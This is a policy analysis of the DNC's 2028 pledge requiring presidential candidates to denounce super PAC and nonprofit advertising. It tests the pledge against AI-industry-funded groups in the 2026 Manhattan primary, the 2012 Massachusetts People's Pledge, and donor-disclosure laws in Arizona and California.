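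The pledge would be even harder to apply to committees at the edge of a network. In June 2026, Jorge Badillo signed a spending report for Jobs and Democracy and the pre-primary report for Dream NYC, two super PACs supporting Alex Bores for Congress in Manhattan. This overlap is a reason to ask whether they were connected, but it doesn't show common control, because professional treasurers often do the paperwork for many unrelated committees. Koltai also found that Public First Action funded three super PACs, and Dream NYC isn't one of them.

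### A committee formed just before a deadline

A new super PAC can keep its donors secret for months, but a rival campaign could still report the PAC's ads to the DNC. Timing is the bigger problem, because Hornedo reads the pledge as requiring a campaign to denounce ads only after the DNC has notified it.

The DNC hasn't published its deadlines, so these dates are invented. Suppose campaigns must report ads by 1 June for a debate on 20 June. A new super PAC registers on 28 May and runs its first ad on 2 June. A rival reports the ad that afternoon, but the report counts only towards the July debate, so the candidate appears on 20 June without having denounced anything.

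The super PAC might have shut down by July. Under the published terms, the candidate would presumably still have to denounce it, though denouncing a defunct committee would have little effect. Its backers could start another super PAC just after the July deadline, and repeat this after each later deadline so that every denunciation came one debate after the ads.

The midterms showed that organisers can build a chain of groups quickly. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, describes a cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the campaign. At least $26 million of their money came from a nonprofit that had formed only weeks earlier and doesn't have to name its donors. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit. If the same groups ran ads in the presidential primary, candidates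 would have to denounce the super PACs but not the nonprofit, unless it bought ads too.

A committee can also change which candidate it supports after raising money. City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC Progressive Unity Fund raised money to support Antonio Reynoso, a congressional candidate in Brooklyn and Queens, and then switched to supporting only Adriano Espaillat, who represents Upper Manhattan and part of the Bronx. Donations meant for Reynoso moved to two other super PACs, including Real Fight NYC, a new one created to help him. The filings became public nearly a month after the primary.

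The pledge doesn't apply to House races, but if it did, each candidate would denounce whichever super PAC advertised for him, regardless of which candidate the donors had wanted to help. Nobody would have to trace the transfers first.

### Sponsors the pledge leaves out

The sponsor test produces a very different result when the last transfer goes to a group outside the two named types, such as an LLC that buys ads in its own name.

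Buying ads through an LLC would be awkward for a super PAC. If Leading the Future gave $1 million to an LLC that then bought presidential ads, the payment should appear in Leading the Future's next regular report, and a rival could argue that the super PAC was the real sponsor. An LLC that exists mainly to influence elections may also have to register with the FEC as a political committee, and could then count as a super PAC under the DNC's definition.

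Money from a nonprofit would be harder to trace, because Build American AI or Public First Action could pay an LLC without listing the payment in a regular FEC report. Even if a rival campaign proved where the money came from, the pledge wouldn't clearly cover the ad, because the DNC's terms don't mention a sponsor's funders.

More simply, an AI company could pay a trade association, which could then buy an ad in its own name. No candidate would have to respond to the ad, even if it was identical to one from Jobs and Democracy or Think Big. Neither AI network is known to have used such a route to avoid a rule like this one.

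The pledge may not cover American Mission Florida, which received $3 million from Leading the Future. The DNC defines a super PAC as a "federal political committee", which seems to exclude a committee registered only under Florida law. But if such a committee spent heavily on a presidential primary, it might have to register with the FEC, and the DNC could then treat it as covered. The pledge has separate rules for state party committees.

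### When nobody can confirm a nonprofit's tax status

A new nonprofit can be much harder to classify than a super PAC because it may start work before the IRS recognises it as a 501(c)(4), and its first annual return may not appear for more than a year.

Suppose a fictional group called Americans for Tomorrow buys television ads for a candidate three weeks before a debate. It describes itself as a nonprofit but doesn't say which kind. The candidate must denounce it if it is a 501(c)(4), but not if it is a trade association under section 501(c)(6).

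The DNC would have to choose who bears the risk of a mistake. It could reject the complaint unless the rival campaign proves the group's status, which would reward sponsors for staying vague. It could assume that an unidentified nonprofit is covered, but it might then bar a candidate from a debate because of an ad that the pledge doesn't cover. It could also ask the sponsor, though the sponsor hasn't signed anything and doesn't have to reply.

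Identifying the group's donors wouldn't necessarily show whether it was a 501(c)(4). A rival campaign could learn that all the money came from one AI investor and still not know the group's tax status. The relevant documents are the group's legal papers and its correspondence with the IRS. There is no such doubt about Build American AI or Public First Action, because both are publicly known as 501(c)(4)s.

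### AI ads that name no candidate

An ad that only asks viewers to support a national AI law would almost certainly fall outside the pledge, even if Build American AI or Public First Action paid for it. The pledge's text, which Greenwood quotes, covers advertising "promoting my presidential primary candidacy" or opposing a Democratic opponent's. An ad about a policy doesn't do either of these just because a candidate likes the policy.

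An early ad against Bores in the Manhattan race argued that laws like the one he had sponsored in New York would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). Much of the later advertising against him was about immigration enforcement and Palantir. In a presidential primary, an ad like the early one would have met the message test because it opposed a candidate. If it had made the same argument without mentioning a candidate, it would probably have been an issue ad that nobody had to denounce.

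Some ads would fall between these two. An ad might show a candidate's face without naming them, or praise "the senator who wrote the AI safety bill" when only one person fits that description. It would be odd to let a sponsor avoid the pledge by leaving out a name that every viewer could fill in. But the DNC hasn't said whether an ad must identify a candidate for the pledge to apply, or how clearly.

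An ad's audience and timing could also matter. If a candidate had centred a campaign on a national AI law, a group could run ads for that law in New Hampshire the week before the state voted. A rival might reasonably say that the ads promoted the candidate, and the sponsor could reply that it had run the same ads in twenty other states. The sponsor probably has the better argument under the present wording, because the DNC's test concerns what the spending promotes and the ad itself promotes a law.

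### Build American AI's influencer campaign

Build American AI has already tried influencer advertising, which would test the pledge's limits. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a hostile press release, reprints parts of a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that spread the nonprofit's message. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the client wanted creators to mention China and why beating it mattered.

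In one of the sample lines the nonprofit supplied, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI and worries that it could take American jobs and children's data. The campaign began with lifestyle and family creators whose audiences leaned left, and a briefing document described plans to add political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle accounts.

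Two of the creators WIRED described, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, labelled their posts as ads but didn't say whom the ads were for. Madson had 412,000 Instagram followers. WIRED learned of the campaign only because the agency had invited Lorenz to take part, and other creators later confirmed the details.

The posts and script that WIRED described wouldn't require a denunciation, because they promoted American AI and not a candidate. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4). If it paid the same people to praise a Democrat running for president, the message would promote a candidacy, and the need for a denunciation would depend on whether a paid post is "digital" advertising.

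A post that a nonprofit pays a creator to publish probably counts as an ad under the pledge. The nonprofit would have paid for the message, and the creators called such posts ads. Paying through an agency shouldn't matter, just as paying a television station through a media buyer doesn't change who sponsors a commercial. But the DNC may have meant advertising space bought from a platform, not a fee to a person who posts on their own account. Its terms exclude text messages, so they don't cover everything that reaches a phone.

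Even if the DNC counted such posts, the pledge couldn't work until a rival campaign discovered who had paid for them. A contract, a briefing document or a creator willing to talk would help more than an FEC report. Since the rule applies once per organisation, one statement would cover every video, even if the organisation spent $1 million on 200 videos at $5,000 each.

The same reasoning would apply if Public First Action hired influencers to support a candidate.

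### Replaying the Manhattan primary

The 2026 primary in New York's 12th district can test the rules on real committees. Suppose the pledge had covered House races and every candidate had signed it. City & State (2026) counted eight candidates on the ballot.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed four AI-linked super PACs that had spent on the race by early June. Think Big opposed Bores, while Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC supported him. A fifth super PAC, Stand for New York, backed Micah Lasher, who won. It had no AI money, and its only funder was former mayor Mike Bloomberg, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*.

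| Sponsor | Position | Who would have had to denounce it | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | His seven opponents | 7 |
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | Bores | 1 |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Bores | 1 |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | Bores | 1 |
| Stand for New York | For Lasher | Lasher | 1 |
| Total | | | 11 |

This assumes that rivals reported every sponsor and that the committees ran only these kinds of ads. If one of Bores's supporters had also attacked Lasher, for example, the other six candidates would each have had to make another statement. If the DNC had counted Jobs and Democracy and Dream NYC as one organisation, the total would have fallen to ten.

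Bores would have made three statements, more than anyone else, although West Side Spirit reported that he was also the target of the most attack ads. Lasher would have made two. The other six candidates would have made one each, about ads they had no part in. Those six might have included Jack Schlossberg, whom the New York City Board of Elections' *Primary Contest List* (2026) named as a candidate in May.

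Nobody would have had to denounce Leading the Future, Public First Action or Public First PAC, because none of them bought ads in the race. The published terms wouldn't have required any statement to name the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz, Bloomberg or the employees who gave to Public First PAC. They also wouldn't have required Bores to mention Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded one of the super PACs helping him, according to City & State.

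The number of statements is a poor measure of the amount of money. Fortune (2026) put the AI groups' spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. That $27 million total is higher than Sledge's count of $21.3 million, probably because Fortune included super PACs outside the two main networks. If Think Big spent $8 million of Sledge's total, the Public First network spent about $13 million.

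Jobs and Democracy had spent less than $500,000 on Bores by mid-April. If he had denounced it then, his statement would have covered more than 95% of the network's eventual spending in advance, and he would not have had to do anything further. The Jobs and Democracy report from 10 June put its spending on the race at $3.9 million, which suggests around $9 million came in the final two weeks.

Stand for New York, Bloomberg's super PAC, had spent nearly $8.5 million on the race by its 9 June filing, which lists television or other media time and direct mail. The rule would have treated it the same way as the AI groups, so Lasher would have had to denounce it once as well.

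City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) described voters receiving political texts, voicemails and mailers, of which the pledge would have covered only the mailers.

### What voters would learn from a denunciation

In his victory speech, Lasher voluntarily told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Voters could easily tell whom he meant, but OpenAI itself hadn't funded the network attacking Bores, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections. A statement under the pledge would have named Think Big, which would have been more accurate but meant much less to someone who hadn't followed the funding.

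Reporters use the better-known names too. Fortune and West Side Spirit both attributed the ads against Bores to Leading the Future, while City & State named Think Big. A voter who read the first two and then heard Lasher denounce Think Big might not have realised he meant the same ads.

Voters could have looked up who gave to You Can Push Back in May, because its report for that month reached the FEC on 10 June, almost two weeks before the vote. But with a week to go, Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) warned that reporting schedules would keep voters from knowing who was behind much of the super PAC money until after the election. Voters wouldn't have learned who those donors were from a denunciation that named only the sponsor.

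### Is the sponsor the right thing to test?

The main advantage of a sponsor-based rule is that the DNC can apply it quickly. In an ordinary case, someone can read the notice on the ad, check the FEC's register and reach an answer within an hour. The campaigns would have little to argue about, which matters when a ruling could keep a candidate off a debate stage.

A rule based on original donors would need far more evidence than the sponsor test. Even complete reports can't show whose money bought a particular Think Big ad, and most of the money behind Jobs and Democracy can be traced only to a nonprofit. If the DNC required a denunciation only when it could prove that an AI company or billionaire had paid for an ad, the groups that disclosed least would be the least likely to face one, a problem the sponsor test avoids.

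Promises about the source of money also have gaps. Kalra (2026) found in *How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off* that swing-district candidates who had promised not to take corporate PAC money were still benefiting from it.

However, the rule doesn't require anyone to name the funder, whom voters often most want to know about. If a Republican-funded super PAC like Lead Left promoted a Democrat for president, the candidate would have to denounce it, but the statement could leave out who funded the group, and voters might mistake it for another Democratic group.

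The rule also calls for a denunciation when money is spent through a super PAC but not through a trade association, so a large donor who wanted to avoid one could pay for the same ad through a trade association.

On balance, the sponsor is a sensible test for whether a candidate must make a statement, but a poor guide to what that statement should tell voters. The DNC hasn't yet published the statement's wording, so it could keep this simple test and still have the statement say more about who is behind a group when the public record shows it.

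| Case | Likely result | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC buys an ad with another super PAC's money | Denounce the buyer only | Whether the DNC would look behind a sponsor that another group directs |
| One network uses several sponsors | Denounce each sponsor once | Whether linked groups count as one organisation |
| New super PAC advertises just before or after a deadline | Covered, but perhaps only for the next debate | How fast the DNC will rule |
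| Transfer ends at an LLC or trade association that buys the ad | No denunciation | Whether the DNC would ever treat the funder as the sponsor |
| Transfer ends at a state committee that buys the ad | Probably no denunciation, unless it counts as a federal committee | How the DNC would treat a state committee active in a federal race |
| Nonprofit's tax status is unknown | Depends on who must prove it | The burden of proof, and what happens if the answer comes late |
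| AI issue ad names no candidate | Probably no denunciation | Whether a face, description or slogan is enough to identify someone |
| Influencers promote AI but no candidate | No denunciation | Little, on the scripts made public |
| A 501(c)(4) pays influencers to promote a candidate | Probably a denunciation, if a rival can identify the sponsor | Whether a paid post counts as digital advertising |

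## Can a required denunciation reduce outside spending?

A required denunciation probably wouldn't reduce outside spending by much, because a super PAC loses nothing when a candidate denounces it and can go on buying ads. A similar agreement kept nearly all outside groups off the air in a 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, but it made candidates pay when outside ads helped them, while the DNC requires only a statement.

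Supporters of the pledge make fairly modest claims for it. Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, called it an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie, 2026, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*). In the endorsements the DNC collected, Bernie Sanders says voters, not billionaires and their super PACs, should choose presidential candidates, and he asks the party to extend the effort to House and Senate races. Elizabeth Warren hopes candidates will "embrace" the pledge as well as take it. Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, credits the party with discouraging the use of these groups, but says voters will watch whether candidates' actions match their words. None of the three predicts how much less the groups will spend. Common Dreams reported that Sanders had earlier expressed doubts about relying on a pledge alone.

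### How a statement might change behaviour

A required denunciation could embarrass a candidate, who would have to reject a group spending millions on their behalf. To avoid this, the candidate might publicly ask the group to stop. Our Revolution (2026), Larry Cohen's group, plans to add to the pressure by tracking whether candidates speak out when super PACs help them.

But embarrassment works best on a candidate who stands out, and few may stand out in 2028. Otterbein reported that most likely contenders were expected to rely on super PACs. If they all complete the same statement, voters have little reason to hold it against any one of them.

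A denunciation could also put off donors. Some people give to a super PAC partly because they hope the candidate will be grateful, and a public rebuke might make them doubt that. But they will know the DNC required the statement and supplied the text, so they will learn almost nothing from it about what the candidate thinks. Money for attack ads is even harder to discourage, because the donor doesn't need anyone's gratitude. Think Big's ads against Alex Bores would have done the same damage even if all seven of his opponents had denounced them.

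Voters might learn something from a denunciation if they hear about it. So far the DNC has said only that it will post the statements on its tracker. Few voters are likely to visit the tracker, whereas a super PAC can show the same ad to the same voter twenty times.

The pledge seems most likely to change how openly candidates welcome outside help. Barack Obama said in 2010 that *Citizens United* had given a "green light" to special interest money, but in 2012 his team openly promoted a super PAC supporting him. Joe Biden's campaign dropped its opposition to super PACs during the 2020 primary. Elizabeth Warren, who had campaigned against them, declined to disavow one formed to help her in that primary, arguing that she shouldn't have to give up that support while her rivals kept theirs.

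The pledge weakens Warren's argument because it applies to every candidate who wants to debate. A candidate who praised a super PAC in March and denounced it in June would look foolish, so campaigns may stop publicly praising these groups. The groups could then raise less money, since donors often take a candidate's praise as a sign that the candidate wants them to give.

Candidates who denounce outside ads could still signal to super PACs indirectly. The American Prospect (2026), a liberal magazine, describes how candidates post "red box" messages on their public websites to suggest what a friendly super PAC should say. Because the messages are public, campaigns can argue that they aren't coordinating. The DNC's published terms don't forbid red box messages.

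### The 2012 People's Pledge

The best evidence on such agreements comes from the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race between the Republican incumbent, Scott Brown, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren. Outside groups had already spent millions on ads when the two signed the "People's Pledge" in January 2012. If a group ran a broadcast, cable, satellite or online ad that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign had to pay half the ad's cost to a charity chosen by the opponent.

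In *Contracting Around Citizens United*, Sitaraman (2014) calls this a self-enforcing contract. A group that wants Brown to win has a reason to stay out, because its ad would take money from his campaign. Sitaraman was Warren's policy director and senior counsel when the campaigns drafted the agreement, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the record supports him on the main point. Outside groups ran ads for Brown twice in March, he paid the penalty, and no others aired before the election.

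Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* compared the race with three other competitive Senate races that year, in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio.

| Measure | Massachusetts | The other three states |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups' share of all spending | 9% | 57% on average |
| Outside spending | $8 million | $135 million in total, or about $45 million each |
| Money from undisclosed donors | $3.3 million | $13.6 million to $19.8 million each |
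| Share of television ads that were negative | 36% | 84% on average |

Common Cause campaigns for such pledges, and four races are too few to separate the pledge's effect from other differences between the states. The Brown and Warren campaigns also spent about $77 million together, more than the candidates in any earlier Senate race, so the outside share would have looked small even without the pledge. But in dollars, too, outside groups spent less than a fifth as much in Massachusetts as on average in the other three states, and part of the $8 million may date from before the agreement.

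The difference in negative ads is harder to explain. In the other states, outside groups outspent the candidates by 34%, and more than 95% of the groups' ads were negative, according to Common Cause. If each side's share of ads matched its share of spending, outside groups ran about 57% of the ads. Roughly two-thirds of the candidates' ads must then have been negative for the overall share of negative ads to reach 84%. In Massachusetts, where the candidates ran nearly all the ads, only 36% of ads were negative.

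Removing the outside groups therefore explains only part of the difference. Brown and Warren also attacked each other less than candidates did elsewhere, perhaps because nobody else could run attack ads on television for them. In Roll Call's *Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From People's Pledge* (2012), Mary Anne Marsh, a Democratic strategist in Massachusetts, said that having to "own" his attacks had hurt Brown. Republicans said that Warren's ads had hurt him.

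Some of the outside money moved to forms of campaigning the agreement didn't cover. A column in The Patriot Post (2013) argued that the pledge had failed, citing a Boston Globe report on a "blizzard of attack mailings" and $6.6 million in outside spending. That is lower than Common Cause's figure of $8 million, and both are far below what groups spent in the other three states. Dooling, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch, found that the conservative nonprofit Crossroads GPS had spent $215,875 against Warren, all of it on robocalls.

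The DNC's pledge covers mail but, like the 2012 agreement, leaves out robocalls.

### A payment or a statement?

A payment that rises with a group's spending can deter the group in a way that a fixed statement can't. Suppose a super PAC spends $1 million on ads for a candidate who has signed the People's Pledge. The candidate's campaign must then pay $500,000. If a campaign dollar is worth as much as a super PAC dollar, the candidate is still $500,000 ahead.

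But a campaign dollar is usually worth more than an outside dollar, because broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest rates close to an election and a campaign controls its own message. Campaign money is also harder to replace. Hornedo gives the limit on an individual's gift to a candidate as $3,500 per election, so a campaign would need at least 143 new donors to replace $500,000 for the primary.

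If a campaign dollar is worth *v* super PAC dollars, the net benefit of the $1 million ad campaign is:

$1,000,000 − (*v* × $500,000)

The ads stop helping once *v* reaches 2. That threshold would fall to about 1.33 with a 75% penalty and to 1 with a 100% penalty. Even below the threshold, the group has to spend more for the same result.

The DNC's pledge has no such threshold. A candidate may lose some goodwill by completing a statement, but the loss is the same whether the sponsor spends $100,000 or $20 million, and the candidate completes only one statement for each organisation. The pledge might therefore deter a small local group that planned one mailing, but it gives a network with tens of millions of dollars much less reason to hold back.

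| | People's Pledge, 2012 | DNC pledge, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Both candidates, if they can agree | Every candidate who wants to debate |
| Cost to the candidate if a group spends $100,000 on supportive ads | $50,000 | One statement |
| Cost if the same group spends $20 million | $10 million | The same statement |
| Result of breaking the promise | Bad publicity | Exclusion from a debate |
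| Mail | Not covered | Covered |
| Robocalls and canvassing | Not covered | Not covered |

The DNC's design has an advantage over the People's Pledge in the first row, because candidates could refuse the Pledge and lose only some good press, and most did refuse.

### Why so few candidates copied it

Brown and Warren had different reasons to sign. Ads by outside groups, particularly the League of Conservation Voters, had been hurting Brown's image, and a campaign aide told Roll Call that Brown would have been "left for dead" if the ads had continued. Warren gained time to introduce herself before anyone attacked her on television. Jason Kauppi, a Republican consultant, thought the agreement worked only because the two campaigns were about evenly matched financially.

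Other candidates rarely found themselves in that position. WGBH (2012) reported that early attempts in Montana and Virginia had failed by May 2012. In 2013 Edward Markey and Stephen Lynch signed a version for the Democratic primary in a special Senate election in Massachusetts, and five Democrats later signed one in the race for Markey's old House seat. But Gabriel Gomez, Markey's Republican opponent for the Senate, refused when Markey asked him to sign, saying that Markey could make the promise because he had built up so much money during his decades in Congress.

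Outside groups then spent about $4.5 million helping Markey and $1.4 million helping Gomez, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. Most of the money helping Gomez came from a two-week-old super PAC funded solely by a California winemaker. The $5.9 million total was less than outside groups spent on the 2012 race, but the general election campaign lasted only about two months, and much of the money paid for television and radio ads.

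Candidates proposed the pledge in 18 races in 2014, up from two in 2012, according to Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014), though Public Citizen and Common Cause had written to candidates in more than 100 races. Public Citizen says the pledge has an "almost perfect" record where candidates sign jointly, but candidates are most likely to sign where they expect it to suit them.

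Candidates also began proposing the pledge as a way to attack opponents who were unlikely to accept it. When Alison Lundergan Grimes challenged Senator Mitch McConnell to sign in Kentucky, his campaign accused her of being willing to "barter our First Amendment rights away", according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014). Mark Begich's campaign in Alaska called a similar proposal a political ploy because his opponent hadn't tried to negotiate it first. Brown himself turned down the pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, which Public Citizen criticized in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* (2014).

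Rhode Island's 2014 Democratic primary for governor is a closer parallel to 2028 because it had more than two main candidates. Gina Raimondo, Angel Taveras and Clay Pell agreed that whoever benefited from an outside ad would give half its cost to charity. *Rolling Back the Tide* (Crowther 2014), a report for Public Citizen, found only one breach in a race that cost $12 million. A police union paid $1,200 for a newspaper ad attacking Taveras, and both of his opponents agreed to pay.

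Even there, groups found other ways to spend. A super PAC supporting Raimondo put $75,000 into direct mail, which the agreement didn't cover. A public employees' union spent $100,000 making a video and posted it on YouTube without paying to promote it, so the video didn't count as advertising. The DNC's pledge would cover the mail but perhaps not the video.

In March 2026, rival candidates in a New York Democratic primary each proposed one of the two designs. Brad Lander, who was challenging Representative Dan Goldman, proposed a People's Pledge with penalties of 50% for ads by registered PACs and 75% for ads by "dark-money" super PACs. Goldman offered instead to stop all negative messaging and "publicly denounce super PAC spending", The American Prospect reported. The magazine pointed out that Goldman's offer put no campaign money at stake.

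Goldman offered something close to what the DNC now requires. Cohen, who has promoted the People's Pledge for years, helped develop the DNC's rule, so he has backed the weaker penalty in exchange for getting everyone to sign.

### Do voters care about these promises?

Public Citizen's *Poll Shows Strong Bipartisan Support for Agreement by Candidates* (2014) reported that nearly half of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who signed an agreement to curb outside spending. According to Public Citizen's later summary, among people who said the agreement would affect their vote, those who favoured a candidate supporting it outnumbered the rest by five to one.

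An advocacy group commissioned that poll, and people often tell pollsters that an issue matters more to them than it does when they vote. A Roll Call reporter who interviewed people in Massachusetts, however, met nobody with strong feelings about the pledge, even though it had shaped the whole campaign. They did connect each ad with the candidate behind it, and often said they didn't know whether to believe "Scott" or "Elizabeth".

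The 2012 agreement seems to have affected voters mainly by changing who spoke to them. A denunciation in 2028 would leave the super PAC's ad on the air and add a statement from the candidate. The poll was about signing an agreement, so it doesn't show how voters would respond to that combination. Signing also won't set a candidate apart if everyone on the debate stage has signed.

### Would it leave candidates defenceless?

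Chastain (2026) reports in *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless* that Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, is among the Democrats who question whether candidates can risk denouncing super PACs while outside groups can still attack them. But the pledge doesn't stop outside groups from defending a candidate. If Think Big attacked a candidate, Jobs and Democracy could still respond with its own ads, and the candidate would only have to complete a statement about them.

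Emanuel's worry becomes more serious if the pledge partly works. Friendly donors care about a candidate's wishes and might hold back after a denunciation, but hostile donors have no reason to. The People's Pledge addressed this by charging the attacker's preferred candidate, which gave each side a reason to restrain its own allies. The DNC's pledge requires all of the target's rivals to make a statement, including some the attacker may not want to help.

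Candidates who fear attacks usually look for a super PAC of their own. In a 2026 House primary in North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee won by one point after super PACs spent millions helping her. Her progressive opponent, Nida Allam, got more than $1 million in help from a new super PAC set up to offset AIPAC's spending. Cohen told The American Prospect that progressive super PACs are "one step forward, three steps back" because they make the practice look legitimate.

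A related criticism is that the DNC doesn't understand the groups it is trying to restrain. In *With 2028 debates announcement, DNC leans into performative politics, offers little details*, Tharp (2026), a self-described longtime detractor of Martin, credits party officials with good intentions but accuses them of a "drive-by attitude to rule making". His criticism has some force because the pledge doesn't cover super PACs' events and field work, but the DNC did anticipate ads that run before a candidate enters the race.

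### Does it favour some candidates over others?

Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, argues that the pledge turns a demand of the party's left into a condition for debating. Candidates who already oppose super PACs can comply without changing their position, but others, perhaps including Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg and Josh Shapiro, may have to say something they don't believe. Rahmanan also warns that people may accuse the DNC of favouring progressives if it excludes a candidate who refuses to make the statement, and that the pledge becomes a formality if the DNC backs down.

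The DNC replies that moderates support the rule too, and a party official gave Otterbein two examples, Representative Jason Crow and former chair Jaime Harrison. Progressives also benefit from outside groups. Sanders said in 2016 that he didn't have or want a super PAC, but Our Revolution, a nonprofit founded by his allies, backed him in the 2020 race. It functioned "much like a super PAC" and accepted six-figure contributions, according to WHYY's *Democratic pledges against big money come with an asterisk*. Our Revolution has promised to monitor others, but if it bought ads for a candidate in 2028, that candidate would have to denounce it.

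Requiring denunciations probably burdens some candidates more than others. A candidate who has attacked super PACs for years loses nothing by doing it again. The burden is also small if candidates still benefit from the ads they denounce.

A more practical complaint for governors is that senators can move money left over from a Senate campaign into a presidential one, while governors can't transfer money from a state campaign. Hornedo cites Politico figures showing that Senator Mark Kelly had more than $26 million at the end of September 2026 and Senator Cory Booker had about $23 million in mid-November. In 2019, Sanders moved about $12.7 million from earlier campaigns into his presidential race, and Warren moved about $10.4 million.

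Kentucky governor Andy Beshear doesn't expect many of the governors who run to sign the pledge unless the DNC changes it. He has an interest in outside spending himself, since he has an affiliated dark-money group, Heckbent (Sonka and Goodman 2026, *Andy Beshear opposes DNC pledge to denounce dark money in presidential primary*). Hornedo replies that senators had a head start over governors before the pledge and would still have it if the DNC withdrew the pledge. That is true, but a super PAC is one way for a governor to catch up, so the head start would matter more if the pledge did discourage outside spending.

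### Does it threaten free association?

Lauer (2026) argues in *Can Democrats stop 'dark money' by denouncing it?* that the pledge threatens free association and can't stop independent spending. The Institute for Free Speech's *The People’s Pledge Gimmick* (2015) had already called the earlier agreement bad for voters. People who give to a nonprofit exercise a right to join with others, and many prefer to give privately. On this view, a party that makes its candidates condemn such groups may discourage people from giving to them.

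However, the pledge doesn't require any group to name its donors, so it has little direct effect on their privacy. The constitutional objection is also weak, because the First Amendment restrains governments and the DNC is a private organisation. The election lawyers Sandler and Prasad (2026) made this argument about the People's Pledge in *Constitutionality of State Party Actions*, several months before the DNC announced its rule. They concluded that a state party could refuse to let candidates into its debates unless they signed, but couldn't keep them off the ballot for refusing, because a party that controls access to the ballot is exercising the state's power.

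Their memo doesn't answer the whole objection, since pressure from a private party can still discourage people from giving. The memo also concerns state parties, not the DNC. But its reasoning about debates applies to private sponsors in general, and its main example is the Commission on Presidential Debates, which the two national parties created.

If the lawyers are right, the DNC could probably have tied debate places to a financial penalty as well. The size of the field would have been a bigger obstacle than the law. Suppose 20 candidates had signed a People's Pledge and a super PAC spent $1 million attacking one of them. If each of the other 19 owed half the cost, together they would pay $9.5 million for an ad none of them had asked for. A group could also run a weak attack ad against the candidate it supported to drain the other candidates' funds.

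Splitting a single $500,000 penalty among the 19 would reduce each share to about $26,000, though most of them would still be penalized for someone else's ad. Charging candidates only for ads that support them would be fairer, but attack ads like Think Big's against Bores would then carry no penalty.

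## What rules would make an ad's original donors visible?

Arizona has the most thorough rule for revealing an ad's original donors. It requires groups that spend heavily on election ads to trace large donations back to the person or business that earned the money. California and Washington state put funders' names on the ads themselves, where more voters will see them, but those notices can list an intermediary instead of the original donor. A federal bill meant to reveal donors who give through nonprofits has made no recorded progress in Congress since March 2026.

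Suppose an investor gives $2 million to a nonprofit, which gives it to a central super PAC. The central super PAC passes it to a party arm, which spends it on ads for a candidate. Some of Public First Action's money took this route in 2026, through Public First PAC. Under current federal law, a voter sees the party arm's name on the ad and can trace the money through FEC reports to the nonprofit, but not to the investor.

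The state rules apply to state and local elections, so they wouldn't cover ads in a presidential primary. They are useful as models for Congress or the DNC.

### Tracing money to its source in Arizona

Arizona voters approved the Voters' Right to Know Act, or Proposition 211, with 72% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Campaign Finance Sources Disclosure Initiative (2022)*. The act covers groups that use donations to spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns, during one election cycle. People and companies that spend only their own money are exempt. Many PACs are also exempt, but under the statute a PAC loses its exemption if it takes more than $20,000 from one donor. The party arms of both AI networks would have lost the exemption.

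According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the law requires a group to tell a donor, before using a donation for election media, that it may do so and that the donor's name may become public. The group must then wait 21 days, unless the donor consents in writing sooner. A donor who opts out stays anonymous, and the group can't spend that money on election media. Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections would have had much the same effect as opting out.

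The group's public reports must name everyone who supplied more than $5,000 of this money, directly or through others, and every intermediary that passed on more than $5,000. Its ads must name at least the three largest original donors. In the example, the party arm would have to name the investor in its ads and its reports, and the reports would also have to list the nonprofit and the central super PAC as intermediaries.

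The party arm may not know about the investor, though. A donor of more than $5,000 has to identify the sources behind the money only if the recipient asks in writing, and the court found it curious that the law does not expressly require anyone to ask. In practice, a group would probably have to ask, because it must keep records for five years of everyone who directly or indirectly supplied more than $2,500.

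If the nonprofit had pooled the investor's gift with others, someone would still have to decide whose money it passed on.

On 29 June 2026 the court let the law stand, with three of the seven justices dissenting in part. It rejected the argument that the law is invalid in all cases, but allowed two nonprofits and two anonymous donors to return to a lower court and argue that applying it to them violates the state constitution's free-speech clause. Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona's 'dark money' law faces challenge from Republican lawmakers* reports a separate ruling won by Republican legislative leaders, who may also challenge the law.

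### Funders' names on the ad in California and Washington

In California, an ad from an independent committee must name the committee's three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. The party arm's ad would therefore name the central super PAC. It would generally name a donor to that super PAC only if the donor earmarked the money for the committee that bought the ad.

California's reporting rules require more disclosure than its ad notices. A nonprofit that puts more than $50,000 into state elections in a year may have to register and name donors. If it pools its money, it must use a "last in, first out" method, which assumes that the newest donations are spent first. Leading the Future transferred $5 million to Think Big in February 2026. This method would attribute all of it to Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, provided their latest gift had already arrived, while "first in, first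 out" would attribute about half to the Brockmans. A fixed rule prevents groups from choosing the method they prefer.

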